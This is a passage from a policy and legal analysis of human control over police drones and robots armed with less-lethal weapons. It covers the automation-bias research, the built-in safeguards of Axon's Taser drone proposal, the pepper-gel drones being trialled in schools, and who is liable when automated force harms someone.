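Police may not approve force in advance against "anyone with a knife" or "anyone past the fence", because they have to judge each person's conduct. Brehm calls this the duty to "individuate" force and supports it with cases in which governments relied on zones and warnings.

In one case, Turkish security forces had laid mines around their station. A boy called Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The authorities had fenced the area, put up signs and told nearby villagers about the mines, but in 2006 the European Court of Human Rights found these measures clearly insufficient, partly because the mines lay on the village's grazing land.

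Brehm argues that a weapon that recognised children and shepherds would not solve the problem, because suspects also have a right to life. She draws on cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, where Turkish forces shot people who had crossed the ceasefire line. Ignoring a warning, carrying a weapon and wearing an enemy uniform are the kinds of facts an engineer would put in a target profile, but none of them released the authorities from judging whether lethal force was absolutely necessary in each person's case.

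Even prisoners of war have some protection from automatic force. Guards may have grounds to shoot a prisoner who crosses a camp's "death line", but an authoritative 1960 commentary on the Geneva Convention says that "fire may not be opened automatically". A burglar should arguably have at least as much protection from the police.

Brehm leaves room for a computer to choose when to fire, as in Heyns's hostage example, if people have already chosen the target and are watching throughout. The machine's choice would then affect the timing by only a second or two, and the human judgement would still be recent.

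### A checklist for policing

The rules on police force and the duty to judge each person separately suggest seven conditions. These add to the military conditions, because a police operator also needs a reliable weapon and has to understand it.

1. The operator has identified one person. The operator need not know a name, but must be able to point to the person on the screen and describe the conduct that justifies force.
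2. The operator has a current view of the scene, including bystanders. A photograph from two minutes ago may show a man holding a knife that he has since dropped.
3. Someone warns the person where feasible, and leaves time to obey.
4. The operator makes a separate decision for each use of force. A second burst of gel needs its own reason, because the first may have worked.
5. The operator has time to refuse. If nobody answers the software's prompt, the weapon does nothing.
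6. The operator can stop the weapon until the last possible moment.
7. Medical help is close enough to reach anyone the weapon injures.

One person should have all the information when deciding whether to use force. Article 36 made this point about armies in 2016. Information may come from many people and machines, but it has to be combined somewhere in an informed judgement. In *McCann*, each soldier in Gibraltar had part of the information, and none knew how weak the evidence of a bomb was.

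The fifth condition is the easiest to fake. If the screen gives an operator three seconds to press "approve", but a careful person needs ten to check the target's hands and look for bystanders, the police have in effect decided to fire without that check.

### How the school drone measures up

The pepper-gel drones being trialled in American schools are a useful test case for human control because people fly them, but the system depends on speed. The company aims for a drone to reach an attacker within 15 seconds of take-off.

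| Condition | What is known or likely | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One identified person | Pilots search for the attacker on live video, possibly among fleeing students | Strained |
| Current view | Cameras on the drones send live video | Met while the video works |
| Warning | Drones carry sirens; a spoken warning would depend on the equipment and rules | Cannot be judged |
| Separate decisions | A company commander decides on engagement, but one approval might cover several bursts or drones | Cannot be judged |
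| Time to refuse | The plan is to act within about a minute | Strained |
| Power to stop | A pilot can turn away, but cannot take back gel or a collision | Met until the last moment, if the link works |
| Medical help | Ambulance crews may have to wait until police secure the building | Strained |

The 15 seconds cover only the flight, so the drone could hover on arrival while the pilot looks before deciding whether to use force. But if the attacker is shooting, people may die while the pilot checks, and preventing such delays is the reason for having the drones. The company could reduce this conflict by using the siren and strobe light immediately and reserving the gel and ramming for a person whom the pilot has clearly seen with a gun.

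Even with a clear view of a gun, a pilot may not be able to tell whether the person holding it is the attacker. Florida lets some trained school employees carry firearms, and a police officer might arrive in plain clothes. An alert about a gunman would lead the pilots to expect one, much as the dispatcher's update did in Taylor's simulator. The school could reduce this risk by giving the control room photographs of its armed staff, though a pilot would still have to recognise them in a dark corridor.

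The law may excuse the pilots from giving a warning during a shooting, but a warning would be most useful when they are unsure whether an armed person is the shooter, because an armed teacher could respond by putting the gun down. A siren alone would not tell the teacher to do that.

A commander who approves force based on a pilot's description, without watching the same video, is like an officer who acts on a dispatcher's summary. The company could publish its rules for using the drones to settle whether commanders watch the video and whether the two conditions that cannot yet be judged are met.

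### Does human supervision work?

The checklist works only if a person with a clear view and enough time will notice when the software is wrong. The evidence that people do notice is mixed, and very little of it comes from people supervising real weapons.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to a decision to fire. More than 500 people took part in two simulations of a drone attack. They saw a rapid series of images with marks that showed whether each target was an enemy. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether the target was an enemy and whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answers.

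Participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases in one simulation and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

The images passed so fast that participants had good reason to doubt themselves, and they could not look again, as a police operator with a live camera often can. The result is therefore more a warning about rushed decisions than an estimate of how often police would follow a machine's advice.

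More time and training do not necessarily keep people from following a machine's bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Half were free to use or ignore ChatGPT suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw the suggestions without the errors. The trial was small, but the doctors were skilled and were doing their own job at a reasonable pace.

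Supervisors also miss things that the software fails to flag. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students who watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to flag the same events responded correctly to only 59%. A police drone operator could similarly check the man the software highlights and miss the child behind him.

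#### Checking a face match

Face recognition provides better evidence of how well officials check a machine's output, because some already do this as part of their job. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport staff whether a person appeared among eight similar faces picked out by the software. The staff were wrong about half the time, no better than students who had never done the job. Specialist examiners did better by about 20 percentage points, which suggests that people can be selected or trained for this skill, though ordinary experience had not given it to the passport staff.

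Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched operators check matches during six of the London police's trials of live face recognition. Their 2019 report describes 42 matches, of which operators rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

Without the human reviewers in London, police might have stopped many more people. Still, nearly two-thirds of the stops that followed a human check were mistakes. If police had used an armed drone instead of an officer who asks for identification, each mistake could have injured someone.

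#### Evidence that people can resist

Some studies are more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used software that scored the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault.

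People may also be no more likely to believe machines too readily than to believe one another too readily. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments on 2,854 people in the Netherlands, almost half of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This fits Taylor's finding that a dispatcher's words alone could more than double mistaken shootings. Replacing the software with a person who passes on unchecked information would not help much.

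Unlike the people in the drone simulation, the hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence to set against the score. Whether operators have such evidence is probably the best guide to when supervision will work. A police operator who must describe what a man is doing before seeing the software's assessment is much better placed to judge it than one who sees only a red box and a button. No study described here tested that arrangement with a real police weapon, so this remains a reasonable guess.

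### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require.

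He also argued that such rules can make things worse, because they reassure the public about a faulty system and let the agency and its supplier blame whoever was supposed to be watching it. A police chief could buy a drone that often mistakes phones for guns, assign an operator to watch it, and call the result human control.

Green would first require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for this decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and decide whether to approve the system.

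One answer to Green is that oversight can work if governments specify it properly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), say that an overseer needs real power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the right intentions. An exhausted operator lacks self-control, and one whose employer counts refusals as failures may soon lose the right intentions. The four conditions do not establish how often overseers meet them.

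Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to keep a person involved. The person may also be there to justify the decision, to protect the dignity of whoever it affects, or to slow the process down. Someone who catches few mistakes might still be worth having for those reasons, provided lawmakers specify which of these roles they want the person to fill.

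This second answer matters especially for police weapons, because human rights law requires somebody to judge each use of force. If an algorithm ranks building inspections more accurately than its overseer, a city might sensibly drop the overseer, but the police cannot use Green's evidence to justify removing human supervision from a weapon. If no operator can supervise the weapon properly, the lawful response is to do without it.

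Green's proposal would also be fairly easy to apply here. Before buying an armed drone, a police force could run realistic exercises in which the software sometimes marks the wrong person, and count how often operators reject the error. If operators rejected all of 60 wrong suggestions, that would show only that their true error rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is probably below 1% would require them to reject about 300 in a row.

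### One operator and several drones

Police drone programmes are under pressure to use fewer people. In *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Lawrence (2026) reported that Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, thinks reliable autonomous flight could let agencies expand without one operator for every drone. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* (2026) reported that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics Group has announced a demonstration of one person controlling several aircraft.

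Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out in 2003. If *N* is the time a robot can work before it needs attention, and *I* is the time each spell of attention takes, the maximum number of robots is:

*N* / *I* + 1

If a camera drone flies itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle at most ten such drones. This limit is optimistic because it assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time and that the operator loses no time switching between them.

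Brehm's standard is that a person must be continuously engaged in every use of force outside combat, so a drone that is about to use force cannot be left alone at all. *N* is then zero, and the limit is one drone.

Nobody knows when a quiet flight will become a confrontation. Suppose an operator has four drones, each of which needs full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. While one is facing an armed man, there is a 27% chance at any moment that at least one of the other three needs attention too. In practice the chance may be higher, because a single incident can involve several drones.

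Military studies have found that people can manage far more than four. In a 2007 simulation by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, naval personnel redirected missiles in flight, and their performance clearly dropped only when they had 16 missiles rather than eight or 12. But they were assigning missiles to known targets, so they did not have to judge whether a person was a threat, as police officers do.

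A police force could let one person watch several unarmed drones and still meet the checklist if that person had to hand over all the others before any one drone used force. A colleague would already have to be on duty to take them over, which removes much of the saving in staff. One pilot per aircraft would not be enough for the school drones either, because if six pilots all asked the same commander for permission to spray, that commander would be supervising six drones.

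## Which limits can be built into the machine?

A manufacturer can leave the weapon mount off a police drone or robot. If the machine carries a weapon, the manufacturer can add locks, limits on area and dose, and logs. These measures prevent some accidents and misuse, but none of them can determine whether force is lawful, and whoever controls the software can remove most of them.

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed public list of such safeguards. In 2021 Axon, the American company behind the Taser, told its AI ethics board that it planned a Taser module called ION for drones and robots. The list covers the safeguards the board wanted for a trial.

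### No weapon mount

A machine built without a weapon mount has no bracket, power supply or data connection for a weapon, so a false alert, a hacker or an angry officer cannot make it shoot.

People can still improvise weapons from robots and drones, or ram someone with a drone. Dallas police put a bomb on a robot's arm, and soldiers in Germany used a 3D-printed device to drop live grenades from a Skydio drone, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026).

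Even so, adding a mount is harder than removing a software limit. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced an update that made its drones warn pilots about many restricted areas of the United States, such as those around airports, instead of blocking flights there. Customers can remove software limits too, and by 2017 hobbyists had worked out how to disable DJI's restrictions.

To arm a drone fleet that has no weapon mounts, a police force would have to get the hardware, fit it to each drone, and check that the drone still flew and aimed properly. That takes time and money and gives a city council more chance to notice.

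### A lock on every shot

ION's ethics board wanted a "firing lock-out", which would stop an officer from firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the shot complied with the rules. For example, if the rules allowed ION only against armed people, the supervisor would have to confirm that the suspect was armed. The board also ruled out standing instructions, such as to fire at every suspect with a gun.

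The safest version is a separate switch in the firing circuit that the flight and targeting software cannot operate, so a software fault could not fire the weapon. The switch would close for one discharge and then open again, so each shot would need its own approval.

The lock fails if the supervisor approves whatever the screen suggests, as people often did in experiments on human oversight. According to Government Fleet, Axon promised in 2022 that an "authenticated and authorized human operator" would make every decision to use force. Requiring a password confirms who the operator is but does not improve the operator's decisions.

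A lock also delays the use of force. In a 2019 book, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, imagined a drone that let police stop a gunman within two seconds of the first shot, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A supervisor could hardly check anything in that time, so a police force that wanted such speed would be tempted to turn the lock off.

### Limits on area, time and dose

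An area limit compares the drone's position with a map and disables the weapon outside a set boundary. A time limit disables the weapon after, say, ten minutes unless the operator renews permission. Together, these limits could stop police from getting a drone approved for a siege and then using its weapon at a protest across town.

Most drones find their position outdoors from satellite signals, which are weak inside buildings and can be faked. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. An area limit must also allow for the weapon's range. The Taser 7 reaches up to 25 feet, so a drone just inside the boundary could hit someone outside it. An area limit also does not distinguish an attacker from a bystander inside the boundary.

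A dose limit caps the number of shots, the seconds of electric shock or the amount of gel. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American research group, warned in its 2011 guidelines that more than 15 seconds of shock in total may increase the risk of death or serious injury. A Taser drone could therefore be programmed not to give the same person a fourth five-second shock.

To enforce a limit per person, the drone would have to recognise someone it had already targeted, and two drones that kept separate counts could together exceed the limit. Gel doses are harder to measure, because they depend on wind and distance. If the weapon reaches its limit while an attacker is still dangerous, officers may turn to their guns.

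### When the radio link fails

If a drone loses contact with its operator, its weapon should disarm immediately while the drone hovers, lands or flies home. The FAA already asks for something similar from fire-starting forestry drones. After the link returns, the operator should have to arm the weapon again, so that a delayed "fire" command cannot take effect.

A slow link can be more dangerous than a failed one, because the operator may not notice that the picture is out of date. The drone could timestamp each image, and the weapon could lock whenever the operator's latest image was more than half a second old.

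A suspect could exploit this limit by using a radio jammer to disarm the police drone. In Ukraine, manufacturers responded to jamming with software that completes an attack after the pilot loses contact. On a police drone, that software would leave the operator unable to call off the attack if the suspect surrendered.

### Logs and updates

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if somebody alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. A department that controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so an outside body should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

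The log should cover commands, software alerts and the video the operator saw. The ION board wanted video of each whole incident, even if nobody fired. But a log only contains what the machine recorded, including any software errors, such as labelling a phone as a gun.

Secure updates work through digital signatures. The drone installs new software only if the manufacturer has signed it with a secret key, and it refuses older versions with known faults. This keeps out hackers unless they steal the key, but the manufacturer can still sign an update that removes a limit.

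A government may also pressure the manufacturer. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would remove a limit on guessing an iPhone's passcode. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

The ION board saw a benefit in selling ION as a service, because Axon could then switch the weapon off for a police force that misused it. To prevent a manufacturer from using the same control to loosen the weapon's limits, a legislature could require an independent laboratory to test and co-sign any update that affected the weapon.

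### What to test before use

The ION board wanted high accuracy in different weather, controls against misfires, and protection from hacking, but it declined to set exact figures. A useful test would have to measure at least these things:

| Measure | How to test it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by group | The same scenes with people of different sexes, ages, skin colours and disabilities | Enough people in each group to reveal rare errors |
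| Crowds and poor light | Actors who move and block one another, at night and in rain | Hits on bystanders as well as misses |
| Delay | Time from an event to the weapon's response | The slowest cases as well as the average |
| Injury | Where probes or gel land, and how people fall | Eye injuries, and falls on stairs or hard ground |

Small delays add up to a full second if the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return. By then, a man with a knife running at five metres a second has moved five metres, or he may have dropped the knife.

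Friedman and colleagues note that most people shocked with a Taser suffer minor injuries or none, but some break bones or injure their heads, and a few die. A probe in the eye can cause blindness. Firing from above could make hits to the face more likely, so results from handheld Tasers do not necessarily apply to drones.

Police also need to know whether officers will use a new weapon instead of a gun or in situations they would otherwise have resolved by talking. The research that Friedman and colleagues review is mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no drop in the use of guns, although it fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included Taser-equipped officers, but those officers may have been more aggressive to begin with. In a Las Vegas training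 exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, though they were in no real danger.

There appears to be no established technical standard that treats a less-lethal weapon and the drone carrying it as a single system. The international standard IEC 62792 describes how to measure an electric-shock weapon's output, and the American standard NFPA 2400 covers how emergency services run drone programmes. A Taser drone could meet both standards even if it hit people in the face.

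### Axon's Taser drone

The ION board spent more than a year on the Taser drone proposal. It quickly ruled out using the drone on protesters or for border patrol, and considered only a small trial in which it might spare officers from shooting an armed person. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even that trial, although it assumed that Axon would adopt every safeguard.

The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The majority took that seriously but doubted that police would follow the rules. The country has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. Technical limits could not make up for a department that failed to discipline misuse.

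Then a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced Taser drones for schools, an idea the board had never evaluated. The drones might sit in the ceilings, and an operator would use the school's cameras to find the attacker. When board members objected that attackers often wear body armour and that drones cannot get through closed doors, the company suggested cutting holes in the doors.

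Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned, and in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) they accused the company of "trading on the tragedy". One of the nine, Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the original trial, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. On 6 June Axon announced a pause in its Taser drone plans, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported.

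Axon never renounced the idea of a Taser drone. In April 2023 it said it saw opportunities to explore "less-lethal robotic payloads", and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. It told The Markup in September 2023 that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. Axon has pledged never to build lethal drones, but that pledge does not rule out drones armed with Tasers.

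Axon estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of a gun in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis. It replaced its ethics board, which had embarrassed the company, with an advisory council. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the council as advising the company's directors on the responsible use of new technology. An Axon executive led the council in 2023, so it was less independent than the ethics board.

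### The robot makers' open letter

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Their letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, is on the website of ANYbotics, one of the signatories. The companies also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. The letter sets no end date, so all six remain formally committed.

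The promise has no exception for police who want to arm one of these robots. But the signatories also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so they were not opposing armed police robots in general.

The robotics firms' pledge against weaponizing general-purpose robots also cannot control resale or companies that did not sign. In August 2022, a Russian company displayed a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher, and journalists identified the robot as a Unitree model. By December, another Chinese company had shown a robot dog with a machine gun that a drone could drop into place, according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

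### Skydio's change of position

In July 2020 Skydio, a large supplier of drones to American police, published the principle "We will not put weapons on our drones". In a podcast interview in June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong and would not stop the military from arming its drones. He confirmed that the US Army had tested grenade droppers on them. DroneXL found that the promise was still on Skydio's website, and the company had not said whether it still applied.

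Bry argued that responsible customers obey such restrictions while terrorists and hostile armies ignore them. He said elected governments should decide how soldiers use the technology. This argument is reasonable for war but weaker for policing, because police forces are not in an arms race with one another, and elected officials in much of the United States have not yet decided anything about armed robots.

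Skydio also has a commercial reason to drop the promise. In March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 Skydio drones for over $52 million, according to DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time*. EFF acknowledges that Bry was answering a question about the military. He did not announce weapons for police or withdraw the company's stated opposition to fully autonomous lethal weapons.

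### When company promises work

A company can act faster than a legislature, and its decision affects every customer at once. Axon paused its drone four days after announcing it. Axon's ethics board had earlier persuaded the company to keep face recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. In each case, the company depended on its reputation, and outsiders knew enough to object publicly.

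A chief executive can use an interview to drop a company's promise not to add weapons, and a competitor can still build them. Campus Guardian Angel is now testing pepper-gel drones in schools, four years after Axon stepped back from a similar plan. A city could make such a promise harder to drop by writing it into the purchase contract, with a refund if the supplier enables a weapon. The city council would have to enforce that clause, because the police might ask for the weapon themselves.

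Fewer companies may soon be making these decisions. On 5 November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio and become the exclusive distributor of its drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The stated aim is to expand drone-as-first-responder programmes. If the deal closes as planned by early 2027, Axon, the leading Taser manufacturer, will control police sales of one of the country's main drone fleets, and its policy on arming those drones will matter more than any other company's.

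## Who is answerable when automated force harms someone?

Under human rights law, the state is answerable for unlawful force by its agents, even if no individual is guilty of anything. It must investigate and give the victim a remedy. Claims against an individual, a city or a company are often harder to win, especially in the United States, where an injured person can prove that force was unconstitutional and still receive nothing. AI makes some of these claims harder to prove and others easier.

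### The duty to investigate

The main international guide to investigating killings by state agents is OHCHR's *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017). It is not a treaty, but international courts have relied on its earlier version. States must investigate every death that their officers may have caused, without waiting for a complaint. The duty covers deaths caused by private security firms that exercise state functions.

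The investigation must be prompt, thorough, independent and transparent. It must examine the chain of command and any "policies and systemic failures" that contributed, as well as whoever fired. After a false AI alert, investigators would therefore have to ask who bought the system and who set its threshold.

The European Court of Human Rights has developed similar rules. In *Hugh Jordan v United Kingdom* (2001), about an unarmed man whom a police officer shot dead in Belfast, the Court objected that the investigators were not independent of the officers involved and that the officer who fired could not be compelled to testify at the inquest. Investigators would face a similar problem if a manufacturer could refuse to hand over its software.

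The protocol covers deaths, but the European Court has extended the duty to people who survive potentially lethal force (*Makaratzis v Greece*, 2004) and to credible claims of serious ill-treatment by police (*Assenov v Bulgaria*, 1998).

An investigator of an automated system would need:

- the machine itself, before the supplier repairs or updates it;
- a copy of the software version and settings in use, including the alert threshold;
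- the raw sensor data, and the video as the operator saw it;
- every alert, score, command and cancellation, with accurate times;
- recordings of what the operator, commander and dispatcher told one another;
- test results and earlier false alerts, with a record of who knew about them;
- the contract, the training records and the orders that approved the system's use.

Evidence from electronic devices is easily lost. In 2017, FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta. The agent who led them there blamed his GPS device, but he had thrown it away, so nobody could check. With a police drone, much of the evidence may be on the supplier's servers. Investigators should copy it themselves, because the supplier may turn out to be at fault.

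### The operator

A prosecutor must normally prove intent, recklessness or serious negligence to convict an operator. An operator who sprayed a man because software had labelled the man's phone a gun could often deny all three.

A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal prosecution. Section 1983, an American federal law from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. But officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier law had "clearly established" that their conduct was illegal. Unless the violation is obvious, judges usually look for an earlier case with very similar facts.

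In *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), a burglary suspect said that Nashville police had let a dog bite him while he sat with his hands raised. The court granted the officers immunity because the closest earlier case involved a suspect who was lying down. The operator of a new type of drone could similarly argue that no court had ruled on anything like it. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful, so the first drone case might not set a precedent that the next victim could use.

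Section 1983 does not cover federal officers, such as border agents. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent for excessive force. People injured by federal agents must usually sue the government itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has many exceptions. The family in the Atlanta raid is suing under that Act, and in 2025 the Supreme Court revived their case without deciding whether they should win.

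### The commander and the agency

Under the UN's Basic Principles, superior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under their command were using unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it. Human Rights Watch argues that this rule fits autonomous weapons badly, because a commander cannot foresee a machine's specific acts or punish the machine. However, a police chief can be at fault for continuing to use a system after a series of false alerts. That fault is harder to prove if only the supplier knew the error rate.

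American cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their employees do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, and proving that usually requires a pattern of similar violations. States cannot be sued for damages under Section 1983.

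AI could make claims against cities easier. An alert threshold affects everyone the system scans, so it looks much more like a policy than one officer's bad decision, which may be a lapse. A log of earlier false alerts that led officers to use force could also help prove a pattern. The claim would be weaker if the supplier had chosen the threshold and nobody with authority in the city had considered it.

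### The state

In international law, a state answers for its officials and for anyone it empowers to exercise public authority, even if they disobey instructions. The victim has to show that the force was unlawful and came from such a person, but not that any individual was guilty. In *McCann*, for example, the United Kingdom lost although the European Court of Human Rights did not blame the soldiers who fired.

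A country's own courts can sometimes hold an institution responsible too. In 2005, London police mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, for a suicide bomber and shot him dead. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the police force of breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held, by 13 votes to 4, that the decision not to prosecute any individual had not violated the right to life.

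The use of AI does little to weaken a claim against the state, because the claim does not depend on what anyone foresaw. The greater difficulty is often finding a court or other body to hear it. The United States, for instance, has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee.

### The contractor and the manufacturer

A private contractor can be liable under Section 1983 if it acts for the state, as a private doctor does when treating prisoners under a state contract. Its employees may also have less protection from lawsuits than police officers do. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison, though in 2012 it granted immunity to a lawyer a city had hired for one investigation. An ordinary negligence claim is often simpler, because employers are normally liable for their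 employees' carelessness at work.

Human Rights Watch points out that American law often protects makers of military equipment. A maker can avoid liability for a design defect if the federal government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of dangers it knew about. But this defence exists to protect federal interests, so a company that sells a standard drone to city police would struggle to use it.

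The EU is about to make claims against manufacturers easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). An injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive also helps with proof:

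- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company may then try to disprove it.

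A company also remains liable for defects in software updates it controls. It cannot reduce a victim's compensation by blaming a third party, such as a police officer who trusted the software's faulty alert too readily.

Still, a weapon that hurts the person its operator aimed at may be working as designed. A gun detector that raises many false alerts is not necessarily defective either, if its maker sold it as a prompt for human review. Advertising that promised more would help the victim, because courts must consider how the company presented the product. The company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI that fails in new ways.

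### How much of the accountability gap remains?

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap:

1. An autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully, although nobody intended or could foresee it.
2. The operator and commander are therefore not criminally responsible.
3. Blaming the programmer or manufacturer would often be unfair, because they have little control over how the weapon behaves in each situation. Victims may also lack the money and information to sue them.
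4. Punishing the machine would be pointless.
5. Nobody is held to account, which violates the victim's right to a remedy.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, compares blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

State responsibility does not require a guilty individual, so the victim can still get compensation and an official finding that the force was unlawful. A machine with good logs may also be easier to investigate than a person. If a system shot a man holding a phone, investigators could run the same software on the same recording, replace the phone with a wallet, and see whether the system would fire again. Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can trace how a deep-learning system reaches a decision, but repeated tests can still reveal what triggers an error if investigators have the right version of the software.

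A killing can also be foreseeable when nobody can predict who the victim will be. If a police chief knows that a weapon misidentifies one phone in a thousand as a gun, the chief can foresee that somebody will be shot. Switching the weapon on in a busy street could then be reckless.

These replies close only part of the gap. If the police tested a weapon properly and it failed in a way that nobody had reason to expect, there may be no one to punish. There may also be no one to punish when a careful officer makes an honest mistake, but a court can still ask the officer why he thought the man he harmed was dangerous, and judge whether that belief was reasonable. When an autonomous weapon harms a man, nobody held any belief about him for a court to examine. The state can pay his family, but it cannot identify anyone who judged that force against him was necessary, as human rights law requires.

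In the United States, victims may also go without compensation because of legal immunity and the limits on suing cities. Congress could remove most of these barriers by changing the law, regardless of how the technology develops.

### A bystander at a public school

Suppose a teacher at a public high school in Florida reports a gunman, and a contractor's pilot in Austin, Texas, sends a drone down the corridor. The pilot sees a student holding a phone, mistakes him for the gunman and rams him with the drone. Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* describes drones that weigh six pounds and fly at up to 60 miles per hour. At that speed, the drone would carry about eight times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour.

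#### Who acted for the state?

The drone pilot works for Campus Guardian Angel, a private company. A draft of its *Master Security Services Agreement* (2025) with a Texas school district identifies the company as a Delaware corporation. Its staff investigate each alert and activate the drones, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026), so possibly no public employee decides to use force.

Public money alone does not make a company part of the state, and private security guards usually do not act on the state's behalf. But Governing reported that the sheriff's office and the school district are partners in the Florida trial. The Florida Legislature also treats stopping an attacker as law enforcement when the state's armed school guardians do it. A court would therefore probably find that the pilot acted for the state, though none has ruled on such a case.

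#### Which law applies?

Florida's negligence law would normally apply because the student was hurt there, and Florida's courts could hear a claim against a pilot in Texas. The federal Constitution applies in both states.

#### What can the student claim?

| Claim | What he must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1983, against the pilot | The pilot acted for the state and used unreasonable force | The pilot's mistake may have been reasonable |
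| Section 1983, against the company or school district | Its own policy caused the violation | One bad decision is not a policy |
| Negligence, against the company | The pilot or company commander was careless | The company may claim the state's immunity |
| Negligence, against the school district | School staff were careless | Florida caps the payment |
| Product liability, against the company | The drone or its software was defective | A pilot's mistake is not a defect |

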